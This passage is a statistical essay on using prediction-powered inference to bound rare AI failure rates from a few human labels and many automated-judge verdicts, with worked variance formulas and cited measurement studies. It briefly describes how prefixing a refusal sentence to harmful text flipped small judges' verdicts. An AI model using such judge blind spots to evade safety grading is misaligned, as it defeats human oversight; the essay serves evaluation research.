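# Why prediction-powered inference gains little when model failures are rare and the judge misses them

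## Estimating a failure rate from a few human labels and many judge verdicts

Prediction-powered inference estimates an average from a small set of trusted measurements and a much larger set of predictions by a machine-learning model. The analyst uses the small set to estimate the predictions' average error, then subtracts that error from the average prediction in the large set. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method with examples from proteomics, astronomy, ecology and other fields where a trusted measurement costs far more than a prediction.

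People who evaluate AI systems are in much the same position. Having a person judge whether a model's answers are acceptable is slow and expensive. A language model can grade hundreds of thousands of answers in the same time, but it will get some of them wrong. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) use prediction-powered inference to compare machine translation systems because they regard human scores as reliable but expensive, and automatic scores as cheap but often biased.

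A developer may want to use the same tools for the narrower purpose of showing that a model fails less often than some small rate, say one output in five hundred. An output is whatever unit the graders assess, such as a single reply or a whole conversation. The failure rate, π, is the probability that a randomly drawn output is a true failure, meaning one that a careful human would label a failure. The judge is an automated grader, often a language model, that flags each output as a failure or passes it.

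### Rates of one in a thousand and below

Developers do report rates this low. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced various kinds of disallowed content in about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations from March 2026. Sexual content appeared in 110.2 of every 100,000 model replies, hateful content in 39.0 and unsafe assistance with self-harm in 3.7. At the self-harm rate, a random sample of 2,000 replies would contain no cases about 93% of the time.

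All of these figures come from GPT-5, which graded the final reply in each conversation. The paper describes its graders as validated but possibly imperfect. False alarms push a measured rate above the true rate and missed failures push it below, and the figure alone does not show which effect is larger. This matters less for the study's main purpose, which was to forecast from simulated conversations how the measured rates would change after release, because the same graders scored both the forecast and the outcome. But using the same graders does not correct for these errors when 3.7 per 100,000 is quoted as the actual rate of unsafe replies.

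Anthropic has published rates in a similar range. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to rate 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for signs that the assistant could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe form, a conversation that could lead the user to a distorted picture of reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. One in a thousand would be 1,500 of the conversations rated, and the paper notes that with so many people using AI, even a low rate means a meaningful number of cases.

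### The standard example

Suppose a model's true failure rate is 0.1%. People label a random sample of n = 2,000 outputs, which the judge also grades. The judge alone grades a further random sample of N = 200,000. It flags half of the true failures and never flags an acceptable output. The expected counts in the judged sample are as follows.

| | Judge flags it | Judge lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
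| True failure | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Acceptable output | 0 | 199,800 | 199,800 |
| Total | 100 | 199,900 | 200,000 |

The rows of this table give the judge's recall and false-alarm rate. Recall, s, is the share of true failures that the judge flags, which is 100 of 200, or 50%. The miss rate, 1 − s, is therefore also 50%. The false-alarm rate, u, is the share of acceptable outputs that the judge wrongly flags, which is zero here.

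The columns give two other rates. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are true failures, 100 of 100. The false omission rate is the share of unflagged outputs that are true failures, 100 of 199,900, or about 0.05%. It is easy to confuse with the miss rate, which is about a thousand times higher in this example. The judge misses half of all failures, but the false omission rate is still low because failures are rare.

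Reading 500 outputs that the judge passed therefore does little to distinguish a judge that catches half the failures from one that catches none. The chance of finding no failure among them is about 78% if the judge catches half, and still about 61% if it catches none.

The assumption of no false alarms favours the judge. With a false-alarm rate of u = 0.1%, the judge would wrongly flag about 200 acceptable outputs in addition to the 100 true failures it catches. Its precision would fall to one third, and its overall flag rate would rise from 0.05% to 0.15%, so it would overstate the failure rate instead of understating it. In general, the judge flags a share πs + (1 − π)u of all outputs.

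Recall also matters for claims that a model has no unknown failures. Before looking at the results, Williams and colleagues set the threshold for counting a new kind of misbehaviour as detectable at about 0.003% of replies. At that rate, 700,000 replies contain 20 cases on average, and the chance of fewer than ten is half a percent. The calculation assumes that the audit finds every new kind that occurs ten times or more. If the audit caught only half the cases and needed to catch ten to recognise a pattern, the threshold would double to about 0.006%.

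### What the human labels can certify alone

The simplest way to bound the failure rate is to ignore the judge and count the failures that people find. Since the developer only wants to show that the rate lies below some limit, a one-sided upper bound is enough. The standard choice is the Clopper–Pearson bound, also called the exact binomial bound. If people find x failures among n randomly drawn outputs, the 95% upper limit U is the failure rate at which a count as low as x would occur with a probability of exactly 5%:

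Σ (from k = 0 to x) C(n, k) · Uᵏ · (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k outputs from n. Any failure rate above U would make a count this low even less likely, so the method excludes it.

When people find no failures, only the first term of the sum remains, so (1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05 and U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, which gives the approximation U ≈ 3/n, the "rule of three". For other counts a computer solves the equation. With 2,000 labels the results are these:

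| Failures found in 2,000 labels | Share found | 95% upper limit | Chance of this count if π = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.15% | 13.5% |
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.24% | 27.1% |
| 2 | 0.10% | 0.31% | 27.1% |

In the remaining 32% of samples, people find three or more failures, and the limit is even higher. To certify a rate below 0.2%, which is twice the true rate, the developer needs a sample with no failures, which happens about once in seven attempts. To certify a rate below 0.1%, people would have to label 2,995 outputs and find no failures. Any method using the judge has to improve on this human-only bound.

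The 95% refers to coverage, the share of repeated samples in which an interval or bound contains the true value. If many teams each drew their own random sample of 2,000 labels from the same model and computed a Clopper–Pearson upper bound, at least 95% of them would get a bound above the true failure rate, whatever that rate is. With so few failures, coverage can be well above 95%. In the standard example, even a team that finds no failures gets a bound of 0.15%, which is above the true rate of 0.1%, so coverage is 100%. If the true rate were just above 0.15%, about one team in twenty would find no failures and report a bound slightly too low, and coverage would be almost exactly 95%.

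Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, found that the two-sided exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval is longer by roughly 1/n than well-regarded approximate intervals, whose coverage is close to 95% on average but can fall below it at particular rates. For 2,000 labels, the difference is 0.05 percentage points, half the failure rate in the standard example, though the formula is a large-sample approximation and is rough when one expects only two failures. Some regulators still require exact intervals, and a developer who makes a safety claim has a similar reason to prefer them, because an upper limit that is too low is the more harmful error.

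### Correcting the judge with the human labels

The judge has graded 200,000 outputs, a hundred times as many as people have, and flags 0.05% of them as failures. The ordinary 95% interval around that share runs from 0.04% to 0.06%, which excludes the true rate of 0.1%. More verdicts would narrow the interval without moving it toward the true rate.

Prediction-powered inference keeps the large sample and uses the human labels to remove the judge's bias. Let J be the share of the N judged outputs that the judge flags, j the share that it flags among the n human-labelled outputs, and H the share of those same n outputs that people label as failures. The estimate of the failure rate is

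estimate = J + (H − j)

The term in brackets is the rectifier: the average of human label minus judge verdict on the human-labelled sample. Each missed failure in that sample adds 1/n to it and each false alarm subtracts 1/n. (The original paper defines the rectifier with the opposite sign and subtracts it, which comes to the same thing.)

Let q be the probability that the judge flags a random output. The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over repeated samples, because

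average of J = q, and average of (H − j) = π − q,
so average of the estimate = q + (π − q) = π.

The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, even if it flags outputs by tossing a coin, or flags every acceptable output and passes every failure. In the standard example, q is 0.05%, the rectifier averages 0.05%, and the two add up to 0.1%.

As the 2023 paper notes, survey statisticians have long known this formula as the difference estimator, which they use when they have rough information about a whole population and careful measurements of a few members. The paper added a general treatment in which the rough information may come from any machine-learning system, with no assumptions about how that system works.

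In a typical sample from the standard example, the judge flags 100 of the 200,000 outputs, so J is 0.05%. People find two failures among the 2,000 labelled outputs, and the judge flagged one of them. Then H is 0.1%, j is 0.05%, and the estimate is 0.05% + (0.1% − 0.05%) = 0.1%. The whole correction comes from the one failure the judge missed.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic later generalised the estimator, because the original version can do worse than the human labels alone when the judge is poor. Their method, described in Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, gives the judge's verdicts an adjustable weight λ:

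estimate = H + λ(J − j)

The formula uses only the human labels when λ = 0, and it is the original estimator with its terms reordered when λ = 1. Suppose people find two failures, the judge flagged neither, and H is 0.1%, j is zero and J is 0.05%. The human labels alone then give an estimate of 0.1%, the original estimator gives 0.15%, and λ = 0.5 gives 0.125%.

The estimate remains unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, since J and j have the same average and their difference averages zero. The analyst can therefore choose the weight purely to reduce variance. The best value is

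λ* = Cov(Y, F) / [(1 + n/N) · Var(F)]

where Y is the human label and F the judge's verdict on the same output, each 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The covariance in the numerator is large when the judge flags the outputs that people also label as failures. In practice nobody knows these quantities, so the method estimates them from the data and plugs them in, a step that its creators call power tuning. In large samples, the tuned estimate never has a higher variance than the human labels alone. How much lower the variance gets is a separate question, and the rectifier's own variance limits the gain.

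### The normal interval

An estimate needs an interval around it, and the usual one relies on the central limit theorem: the average of many independent observations follows a bell curve, approximately, whose width one can estimate from the data. For the human labels alone this gives the Wald interval, which most introductory courses teach:

H ± 1.96 · √[H(1 − H)/n]

The factor is 1.96 because 95% of a bell curve's probability lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. Two failures in 2,000 labels give an estimated failure rate of 0.1% ± 0.14%, so the interval extends below zero.

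For the prediction-powered estimate with λ = 1, the 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 · √[Var(F − Y)/n + Var(F)/N]

with both variances estimated from the samples. The first term is the uncertainty in the rectifier and the second is the uncertainty in the judge's average. In the typical sample above, with one missed failure among the labels, the result is 0.1% ± 0.098%, and nearly all of that width comes from the first term, because n is a hundred times smaller than N.

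This interval has a weaker guarantee than Clopper–Pearson. The 2023 paper proves that its coverage reaches at least 95% in the limit as both samples grow without bound, and also gives separate constructions that do not rely on the limit. Even with a sample of 2,000, a bell curve poorly describes an average that depends on one or two failures. Thulin calls the coverage of the ordinary Wald interval particularly erratic and advises against its general use.

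### Random labels, and a judge that has not seen them

The proof that the estimate is unbiased assumes that the judge errs equally often, on average, in the labelled sample and in the judged sample. This assumption holds if both are random draws from the same population of outputs, but an evaluator can easily violate it.

Suppose people save effort by labelling only outputs that the judge has flagged. In the standard example, every flag is correct, so the human labels match the judge's verdicts on every labelled output. The rectifier is therefore zero, and the estimate is 0.05%, half the true rate, because all the missed failures are among the outputs that nobody labelled. Evaluators can sample outputs with unequal probabilities without this bias if they know each output's probability of selection and weight the labels accordingly.

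Timing can cause a milder form of the same error. Williams and colleagues found that measured misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although changes to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) may explain part of this. If people label outputs from a quiet week, when the true rate is 0.05%, the rectifier will average 0.025%. Adding it to the judge's flag rate of 0.05% from an ordinary week gives 0.075%, a quarter below that week's true rate of 0.1%. The binomial formulas also require independent draws, so 2,000 replies from 100 long conversations provide less information than 2,000 independent replies would.

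The 2023 paper also requires the predictor to be independent of the observed data. A judge's prompt, its flagging threshold and any examples in its instructions therefore must not come from the labels that later correct it. Developers may be strongly tempted to break this condition because they want to fix the failures the judge misses. Suppose human labelers find one failure in the sample that the judge missed. The developer adds that output to the judge's instructions as an example and runs the judge again, and it now flags the output. The rectifier falls from 0.05% to zero. If the example has taught the judge nothing about other kinds of failure, its recall on the remaining outputs is still about 50%, and the estimate drops to 0.05% even though the model's failure rate hasn't changed.

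The remedy is to tune the judge on one set of labels and correct it with another. At a failure rate of 0.1%, this takes many labels, because every thousand tuning labels contain, on average, only one failure to learn from.

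## The variance of the correction when failures are rare

The rectifier accounts for nearly all of the prediction-powered interval's width, so how much the judge helps depends on how much the rectifier varies across random samples of labels. For a judge that only flags or passes, this variance has an exact formula, which becomes simple enough to work out by hand at low failure rates.

### Counting the judge's mistakes

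For a single human-labelled output, the difference D = Y − F between label and verdict has three possible values.

| What happened | D | Probability | Standard example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge missed a failure | 1 | π(1 − s) | 0.05% |
| Judge raised a false alarm | −1 | (1 − π)u | 0 |
| Judge and human agree | 0 | the rest | 99.95% |

The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Here D² equals 1 whenever the judge errs and 0 otherwise, so its average is the judge's overall error rate:

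Var(D) = π(1 − s) + (1 − π)u − [π(1 − s) − (1 − π)u]²

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) derive the same expression for language-model judges in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. The expression holds at any sample size, although they only simulated rates between 10% and 90%. The squared term hardly matters when both kinds of error are rare. In the standard example, it reduces a variance of 0.0005 by 0.00000025.

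Human labels alone have a variance of π(1 − π) per label, which is close to π. Dividing by that gives the share of the human-only variance that remains after the correction at full weight:

Var(D) / Var(Y) ≈ (1 − s) + u/π

With no false alarms, the ratio is the miss rate, so a judge that misses half of all failures leaves half of the variance. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it falls only to √0.5, or about 0.71, of its original value. In the standard example, it falls from 0.071% to 0.050%, which is still half the failure rate.

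Counting gives the same result. On average, people find two failures in 2,000 labels, and the count typically varies by about √2, or 1.4, in either direction. The judge accounts for one of those two failures on average, so only the missed failures are left to chance. Their count averages one and typically varies by about 1.

The 200,000 judge verdicts add only about 1% to the total variance, so grading ten times as many outputs would narrow the interval by less than half a percent. The benefit of extra predictions generally levels off. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) reports simulations with 50 labels in which the benefit rose quickly and then flattened at about 10 to 20 predictions per label. The standard example already has 100 predictions per label.

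The effective sample size is the number of human labels that would give the same variance without the judge. In the standard example, 2,000 labels have an effective sample size of about 3,960. If there are no false alarms and the judged sample is very large, the judge multiplies the effective sample size by 1/(1 − s), where s is its recall. This multiplier is 1.25 at 20% recall, 2 at 50%, and 10 at 90%, so most of the benefit comes from the last few points of recall.

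False alarms add u/π to the ratio, so they matter more when π is small. In the standard example, if the judge wrongly flags one acceptable output in a thousand, false alarms are as common as failures. The ratio is then 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, so at full weight the variance is 50% higher than with the human labels alone.

Two thresholds follow from the formula:

- Misses contribute more variance than false alarms as long as u is below about π(1 − s).
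- Full weight on the judge beats the human labels alone as long as u is below about πs. This is the same as requiring a precision above 50%, since the judge must catch more true failures than it raises false alarms.

At 50% recall, false alarms outweigh misses once the false-alarm rate u exceeds 0.05%, or one per 2,000 acceptable outputs, and the judge is useful at full weight only up to that same rate. At 90% recall, false alarms outweigh misses once u exceeds 0.01%, but the judge remains useful at full weight up to 0.09%.

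### The limit under ideal tuning

Power tuning can do better than full weight, because it lets the analyst discount a judge that raises many false alarms. For any fixed weight λ, the variance of the estimate H + λ(J − j) is

Var(Y)/n + λ² · Var(F) · (1/n + 1/N) − 2λ · Cov(Y, F)/n

This is a parabola in λ. Its lowest point is at the best weight λ* given earlier, and substituting that weight leaves

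[Var(Y)/n] · [1 − ρ² · N/(n + N)]

where ρ is the correlation between the human label and the judge's verdict. When N is much larger than n, the share 1 − ρ² of the human-only variance remains. Chen, Guo and Li turn this into a planning rule: a predictor with a squared correlation of 0.5 halves the number of labels that a study needs.

For yes-or-no labels and verdicts, the squared correlation depends only on the failure rate, the recall and the false-alarm rate. Writing q for the judge's overall flag rate and using the fact that precision is πs/q, it comes to

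ρ² = recall × precision × (1 − q/s)² / [(1 − π)(1 − q)]

The last factor approaches 1 as failures and flags both become rare. It never exceeds 1 for a judge that flags failures more often than acceptable outputs, because q/s is at least as large as both π and q. For such a judge, the product of recall and precision is therefore an upper bound on ρ², and it approximates ρ² when failures and flags are rare. In machine learning, ρ is called the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) in this setting. *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall* (2023) proves the limit stated in its title for the case where correctly passed outputs vastly outnumber all others.

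The effective sample size under ideal tuning is then

at most n / (1 − recall × precision).

The next table applies this to the standard example, holding recall at 50% and varying the false-alarm rate. The limit assumes an unlimited judged sample, and the effective sample sizes use N = 200,000.

| False-alarm rate | Precision | Recall × precision | Limit on the multiplier | Best weight λ* | Effective labels, best weight | Effective labels, full weight |
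|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.99 | 3,960 | 3,960 |
| 0.01% | 83% | 0.42 | 1.71 | 0.82 | 3,400 | 3,300 |
| 0.1% | 33% | 0.17 | 1.20 | 0.33 | 2,390 | 1,320 |
| 1% | 4.8% | 0.02 | 1.02 | 0.05 | 2,050 | 190 |

Here, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of acceptable outputs improves precision by about as much as adding 50 labels to the existing 2,000, though that error rate would be good in many tasks. Using the judge at full weight would leave the developer with the precision of only 190 labels.

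The best weight in the table, λ*, closely follows the judge's precision. Chen, Lu and colleagues show that, apart from a small adjustment for the two sample sizes, λ* is the share of true failures among flagged outputs minus the share among passed outputs. The second share is tiny when failures are rare, so the tuned estimator counts each flag as a fraction of a failure equal to the chance that the flag is right.

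The variance that remains under ideal tuning, per label, also splits into two understandable pieces:

π(1 − s) + πs(1 − precision)

The left term comes from missed failures and is the same as before. The right term comes from the failures the judge caught, because human labels are still needed to determine how many flags are real. It is at most πs, the variance those failures would have contributed with no judge. Tuning therefore limits the harm from false alarms, and having people check every flag could remove that harm entirely. Neither step reduces the variance from misses. When recall is 50% or less, misses account for at least half of the remaining variance, however many false alarms there are.

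Both Chen papers show that the optimally tuned estimator reaches the semiparametric efficiency bound when labels and verdicts are both yes-or-no. This means that in large samples, no well-behaved estimator that uses the same data and assumes nothing more about the judge has a lower variance. The bound depends on the judge returning only a flag or a pass. A graded suspicion score could carry more information if it distinguishes some missed failures from ordinary outputs.

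The limit also assumes that the analyst knows λ*. Estimating it from the labels adds error. For normally distributed data, *No Free Lunch* (2025) derives a minimum correlation below which a weight tuned on the same labels does worse than ignoring the predictions.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests a ρ² of 0.4 or more and regards a judge below 0.2 as too poor to use. These rules of thumb come from simulations of small evaluations, where failures are not especially rare, but they apply to the same ρ². At a failure rate of 0.1% and 50% recall, the judge reaches 0.4 only if it wrongly flags fewer than about one in 8,000 acceptable outputs. It falls below 0.2 if it wrongly flags more than about one in 1,300.

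### The same variance in a 1970 sampling design

Statisticians worked out this variance long before anyone used language models as judges. In 1970, Tenenbein studied a sample in which a cheap but fallible device classifies every unit and an expensive, accurate one classifies a random subsample. Swensen (1988), in *Estimating Change in a Proportion by Combining Measurements*, restates the large-sample variance that Tenenbein found. With M for the total number of units, it is

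π(1 − π) · [(1 − K)/n + K/M]

K, which Swensen calls the reliability coefficient, is the squared correlation between the accurate and fallible classifications. Setting K = ρ² and M = n + N turns this expression into the tuned variance above, because N/[n(n + N)] equals 1/n − 1/(n + N).

Tenenbein's version is easier to interpret. It is a weighted average of two variances, one from accurately labelling n outputs and one from accurately labelling all M. In the standard example K is about 0.5, so about half the weight is on the variance from the 2,000 human labels and half on the variance from a hypothetical 202,000. The second variance is negligible, so the result is about half the variance from the 2,000 human labels alone.

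The estimator behind the formula also looks different from the prediction-powered one. It splits the outputs into flagged and passed, uses the human labels to estimate the failure rate in each group, and weights each rate by that group's share of the whole sample. Suppose people label 2,000 outputs, and the judge correctly flags one of them and misses one failure among the other 1,999. The judge flags 0.05% of all 202,000 outputs. The estimate is 0.05% × 1 + 99.95% × 1/1,999, or 0.1%, as before. But the formula needs at least one flagged output among the labelled ones, and in the standard example about 37% of labelled samples have none.

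Swensen wanted to combine Norway's quarterly labour force interviews with administrative registers, which record whether each person belongs to the labour force but contain errors. In one of the paper's constructed examples, about 55% of people belong to the category of interest, and the register misclassifies 18% of them all. K is still 0.40, so for a single survey the register would cut the variance by up to 40%. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the judge in the standard example is wrong about only 0.15% of outputs, but K is 0.17. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to usefulness when one of the two classes is very rare, since a judge that never flags anything would be right 99.9% of the time and have K = 0.

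### Why false alarms dominate the bias

People who measure rare violations on social media platforms often worry more about false alarms than about misses. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates every day the share of views that go to content breaking a given policy. Human reviewers are too slow and expensive for daily measurement, so a language model labels a random sample weighted toward widely seen and risky content. Pinterest normally reports the resulting rate without correcting for the model's errors.

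The uncorrected rate is the judge's flag rate q, and its error relative to the true rate is approximately

(q − π)/π ≈ u/π − (1 − s)

Missed failures can lower the measured rate by at most 100%, and by only 10% if the judge has 90% recall, but there is no such limit on how much false alarms can raise it. At a true rate of 0.1%, a judge with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and 90% recall gives a measured rate that is 90% too high. Dobi and colleagues conclude that the false-alarm rate dominates the error when violations are rare, and they write their prompts to minimise that rate while keeping recall above a set level.

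This is compatible with the finding that misses limit the gain from a judge, because the two claims concern different quantities. The bias of the uncorrected judge is the difference u/π − (1 − s), so the two kinds of error partly cancel. Both reduce precision, however, because the variance of the rectifier is their sum, u/π + (1 − s).

A judge with 50% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.05% has no bias but still adds little. It misses half of the failures and raises an equal number of false alarms, so it flags 0.1% of outputs, which is the true failure rate. At full weight, it gives no gain in precision over the human labels alone. Even at the best weight, each human label counts as only 1.33 labels used without the judge. In the standard example, the rectifier removes a large bias, but the miss rate that caused the bias still limits the multiplier to two.

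False alarms also account for most of the rectifier's variance when u is above π(1 − s), and reducing them can then be worth some loss of recall. Suppose a judge has 90% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which limits the multiplier to 1.7. A stricter prompt that lowers recall to 60% and the false-alarm rate to 0.01% raises the limit to 2.1. If the stricter prompt had kept recall at 90%, the limit would be 5.3.

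When false alarms reach about a tenth of the measured rate, Dobi and colleagues recommend solving q = πs + (1 − π)u for the true rate, using estimates of s and u from a validation sample. They expect uncertainty about u to dominate the result for rare policies. For a simple random validation sample, this is true if u exceeds roughly π · s(1 − s), which is 0.025% in the standard example. Below that, uncertainty about recall is larger, because the sample contains few failures from which to estimate it.

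### Recalls that researchers have measured

The standard example assumes 50% recall. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) reports some measured values, using 596 responses to harmful requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of attempts to make models misbehave. It treats the majority vote of three human annotators as the truth, and compares a classifier that HarmBench's developers trained for the purpose with three small, general-purpose language models prompted to act as judges.

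The table below shows the limit that each result implies for the multiplier. The last column shows what the limit would be if only 0.1% of outputs were failures and the judge kept the same recall and false-alarm rate.

| Judge | Recall | Precision | Limit with no false alarms | Limit at measured precision | Limit if π = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.974 | 0.835 | 38 | 5.4 | 1.006 |
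| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.648 | 0.810 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.003 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.174 | 0.940 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.003 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.059 | 0.889 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.001 |

The figures in the last column are so poor because harmful responses were common in the benchmark. The reported counts imply that about 270 of the 596 responses, or 45%, were harmful. At that rate, a judge can wrongly flag 16% of acceptable responses, as the classifier did, and still have a precision of 0.835. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the same judge would raise about 160 false alarms for every failure it caught. To keep a precision of 0.835, it could wrongly flag at most about one acceptable output in 5,000.

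The last column is probably too pessimistic for ordinary traffic, because every item in the benchmark is a response to a harmful request, and many of the acceptable ones may look more suspicious than a recipe or a spreadsheet formula. The false-alarm rates of the two Qwen judges also rest on only three and two false alarms respectively. The column for a judge with no false alarms is more reliable because it depends on recall alone. In that column, two of the three language-model judges add about 20% or less to the human sample. Gao did not tune the judges' prompts, so better wording might have raised their recall.

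Recall can also depend on the style of the failures. Gao added a one-sentence refusal to the start of harmful responses that each judge had correctly flagged, without changing the harmful text. This reversed 39% of Phi-3.5-mini's correct verdicts and more than 80% of each Qwen model's, but only 0.4% of the classifier's. If a model tended to apologise before complying, Phi-3.5-mini's recall on its failures might be closer to 40% than 65%, which would lower the limit with no false alarms from 2.8 to about 1.7.

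Gao's judges are small open models, and stronger ones may do better. The Pinterest study includes several newer models, but it reports their scores only relative to a single trained reviewer. On one policy, with prompts written to avoid false alarms, recall was 8 percentage points below the reviewer's for GPT-5.4 and 14 points below for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall was 4 points above the reviewer's, but its false-alarm rate was also 3.3 points higher. If its false-alarm rate were the same on outputs with a failure rate of 0.1%, fewer than 3% of its flags would be right, and the multiplier could not exceed 1.03.

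The gain was also small in data where the outcome is rare. Chen, Guo and Li planned a study to estimate how many of a large set of skin images show melanoma, which is present in 1.8% of them. Without predictions, they would have needed 1,334 pathology-confirmed labels to detect a shift of one percentage point. They tried three simple classifiers with 10,000 further images, and the best lowered the requirement to 1,296 labels, a reduction of under 3%. The classifiers ranked melanomas above harmless lesions reasonably well, with the best doing so for 83% of random pairs, but the squared correlation between their predictions and the diagnosis was below 0.05 for all three.

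The same paper used the same method to estimate the balance of two types of pancreatic cell, each making up roughly half of the sample. A classifier based on 20 genes had a squared correlation of 0.98, and the number of labels needed fell from 785 to 306 with only 500 unlabelled cells. This classifier was far better than the melanoma classifiers, so comparing the two cases does not isolate the effect of rarity. Melanoma is also more common in those images (1.8%) than failures are in the standard example (0.1%), and a classifier with the same recall and false-alarm rate would have lower precision at 0.1% than at 1.8%.

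## Choosing the judge's weight from a handful of failures

Power tuning has to estimate the judge's weight from the human labels, and in the standard example the 2,000 labels contain, on average, only one failure that the judge caught.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic wrote that their tuned intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data". Their proof applies in the limit as the number of labels, n, goes to infinity. The variance of a tuned estimate has a 1/n part, which combines the human-only variance with the judge's contribution, and a 1/n² part, which comes from errors in the estimated weight. In the limit only the 1/n part matters, and the judge cannot increase it. But in the standard example the 1/n² part can be four times as large as the 1/n part.

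### What it costs to estimate the weight

*No Free Lunch* derives the exact variance, at any sample size, of a cross-fitted version of power tuning. The analyst splits the human labels into two halves, estimates the weight on one half, applies it to the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two resulting estimates. Each weight comes from labels other than the ones it adjusts, so the estimate stays unbiased. The theorem assumes an unlimited judged sample, so the analyst knows the judge's flag rate q and the variance of its verdicts exactly.

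C is the covariance between the human label and the judge's verdict, and Ĉ is its estimate from one half of the labels. For a judge that only flags or passes, the variance is the sum of four terms. The last column gives each term multiplied by n², which turns it into a squared count of failures.

| Term | Exact form | When failures are rare | Standard example, × n² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only variance | Var(Y)/n | π/n | 2 |
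| Gain from the judge | −C² / [n · Var(F)] | −πs · precision/n | −1 |
| Loss from estimating C | average of (Ĉ − C)² / [n · Var(F)] | 2 · precision/n² | +2 |
| Dependence between halves | 2C²(1 − 2q)² / [n² · Var(F)²] | 2 · precision²/n² | +2 |
| Total | | | 5 |

The covariance is about πs, the share of outputs that are caught failures, and its estimate Ĉ is about the number of caught failures in one half divided by n/2. A count of rare events has a variance about equal to its mean, so the squared error of Ĉ averages about 2πs/n. Dividing by n · Var(F), which is about nq, gives the approximation 2 · precision/n², because πs/q is the judge's precision. The dependence term arises because each half supplies the outcomes for one estimate and the weight for the other, so the two estimates share some of their error and averaging them cancels less of it.

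The total for the standard example is 2.5 times the human-only variance. The developer would do as well with 800 labels and no judge.

Cross-fitted tuning beats the human labels alone when the gain exceeds the two costs. Dividing all three by precision/n² leaves

nπs > 2(1 + precision)

The left side is the expected number of caught failures among the human labels. The break-even point therefore ranges from two caught failures, when nearly all of the judge's flags are false, to four, when all of them are real. *No Free Lunch* also gives a simpler test, under which cross-fitting is sure to lose if the average squared error in Ĉ exceeds C². Avoiding that condition alone requires two caught failures, and the dependence between halves raises the number.

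The next table compares the rule with the exact expression when 0.1% of outputs fail and the judge has 50% recall. The last two columns give the variance at 2,000 labels as a multiple of the human-only variance, first with the best weight known in advance and then with cross-fitting.

| False-alarm rate | Precision | Labels to break even (rule) | Labels to break even (exact) | Best weight known | Cross-fitted |
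|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 8,000 | 7,990 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.01% | 83% | 7,330 | 7,320 | 0.58 | 2.11 |
| 0.1% | 33% | 5,330 | 5,330 | 0.83 | 1.28 |
| 1% | 4.8% | 4,190 | 4,260 | 0.98 | 1.03 |

Tuning the weight does the most damage when the judge is most precise. Such a judge flags very little, so each caught failure changes the estimated weight a lot. With no false alarms, each half of the labels contains half a caught failure on average. About 61% of halves contain none, which makes the estimated weight zero. One caught failure gives a weight of 2, and two give a weight of 4, while the best weight is about 1. If the judge's verdicts were unrelated to the truth, tuning would multiply the variance by only 1 + 2/(n − 2), an increase of 0.1% at 2,000 labels.

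Achieving a large part of the possible gain takes more human labels than breaking even. Under the same approximation, cross-fitting achieves a fraction 1 − 2(1 + precision)/(nπs) of the gain from the best weight. For the judge with no false alarms, reaching half of that gain requires 16,000 human labels, and reaching 90% requires 80,000.

### Samples in which the judge caught nothing

Analysts usually estimate the weight on the same labels that they then adjust, without splitting them. In about 13.5% of samples from the standard example, people find no failures. Every human label is then zero, so the covariance between the human and judge labels is zero, and so is the weight. The tuned estimate of the failure rate is therefore zero, even if the judge flagged 100 outputs in the judged sample and all of them were real failures. Giving the judge full weight would produce an estimate of 0.05%.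 Splitting the labels does not help, since neither half contains a failure.

In a further 23% of samples, people find failures but the judge catches none of them, so the weight is again zero and the estimate is just the share that people found. When the counts are large, the weight can instead be too large. If people find four failures and the judge flags three of them, the weight is 3 and the estimate is 0.2% + 3 × (0.05% − 0.15%) = −0.1%, which is impossible for a failure rate.

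These errors bias the estimate downward. The weight is too small when the labelled sample contains few caught failures and the judge's verdicts should push the estimate up, and too large when the sample contains many and the verdicts should pull it down. *No Free Lunch* gives the exact bias, which is close to −precision/n for rare failures. In the standard example that is −0.05 percentage points, so the tuned estimate averages 0.05%, no better than the judge's uncorrected flag rate.

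Software can limit the damage by clipping the weight, which means forcing it to lie between 0 and 1. Eyre and Madras (2024) point out in *Regression for the Mean* that an open-source implementation of power tuning does this, although the best weight can in principle fall outside that range. The table below shows the effect of clipping with 2,000 labels, treating failure counts as Poisson-distributed and the judged sample as unlimited. Error means the average squared error relative to that from using the human labels alone.

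| Method | Error, no false alarms | Average estimate | Error, 0.1% false alarms | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
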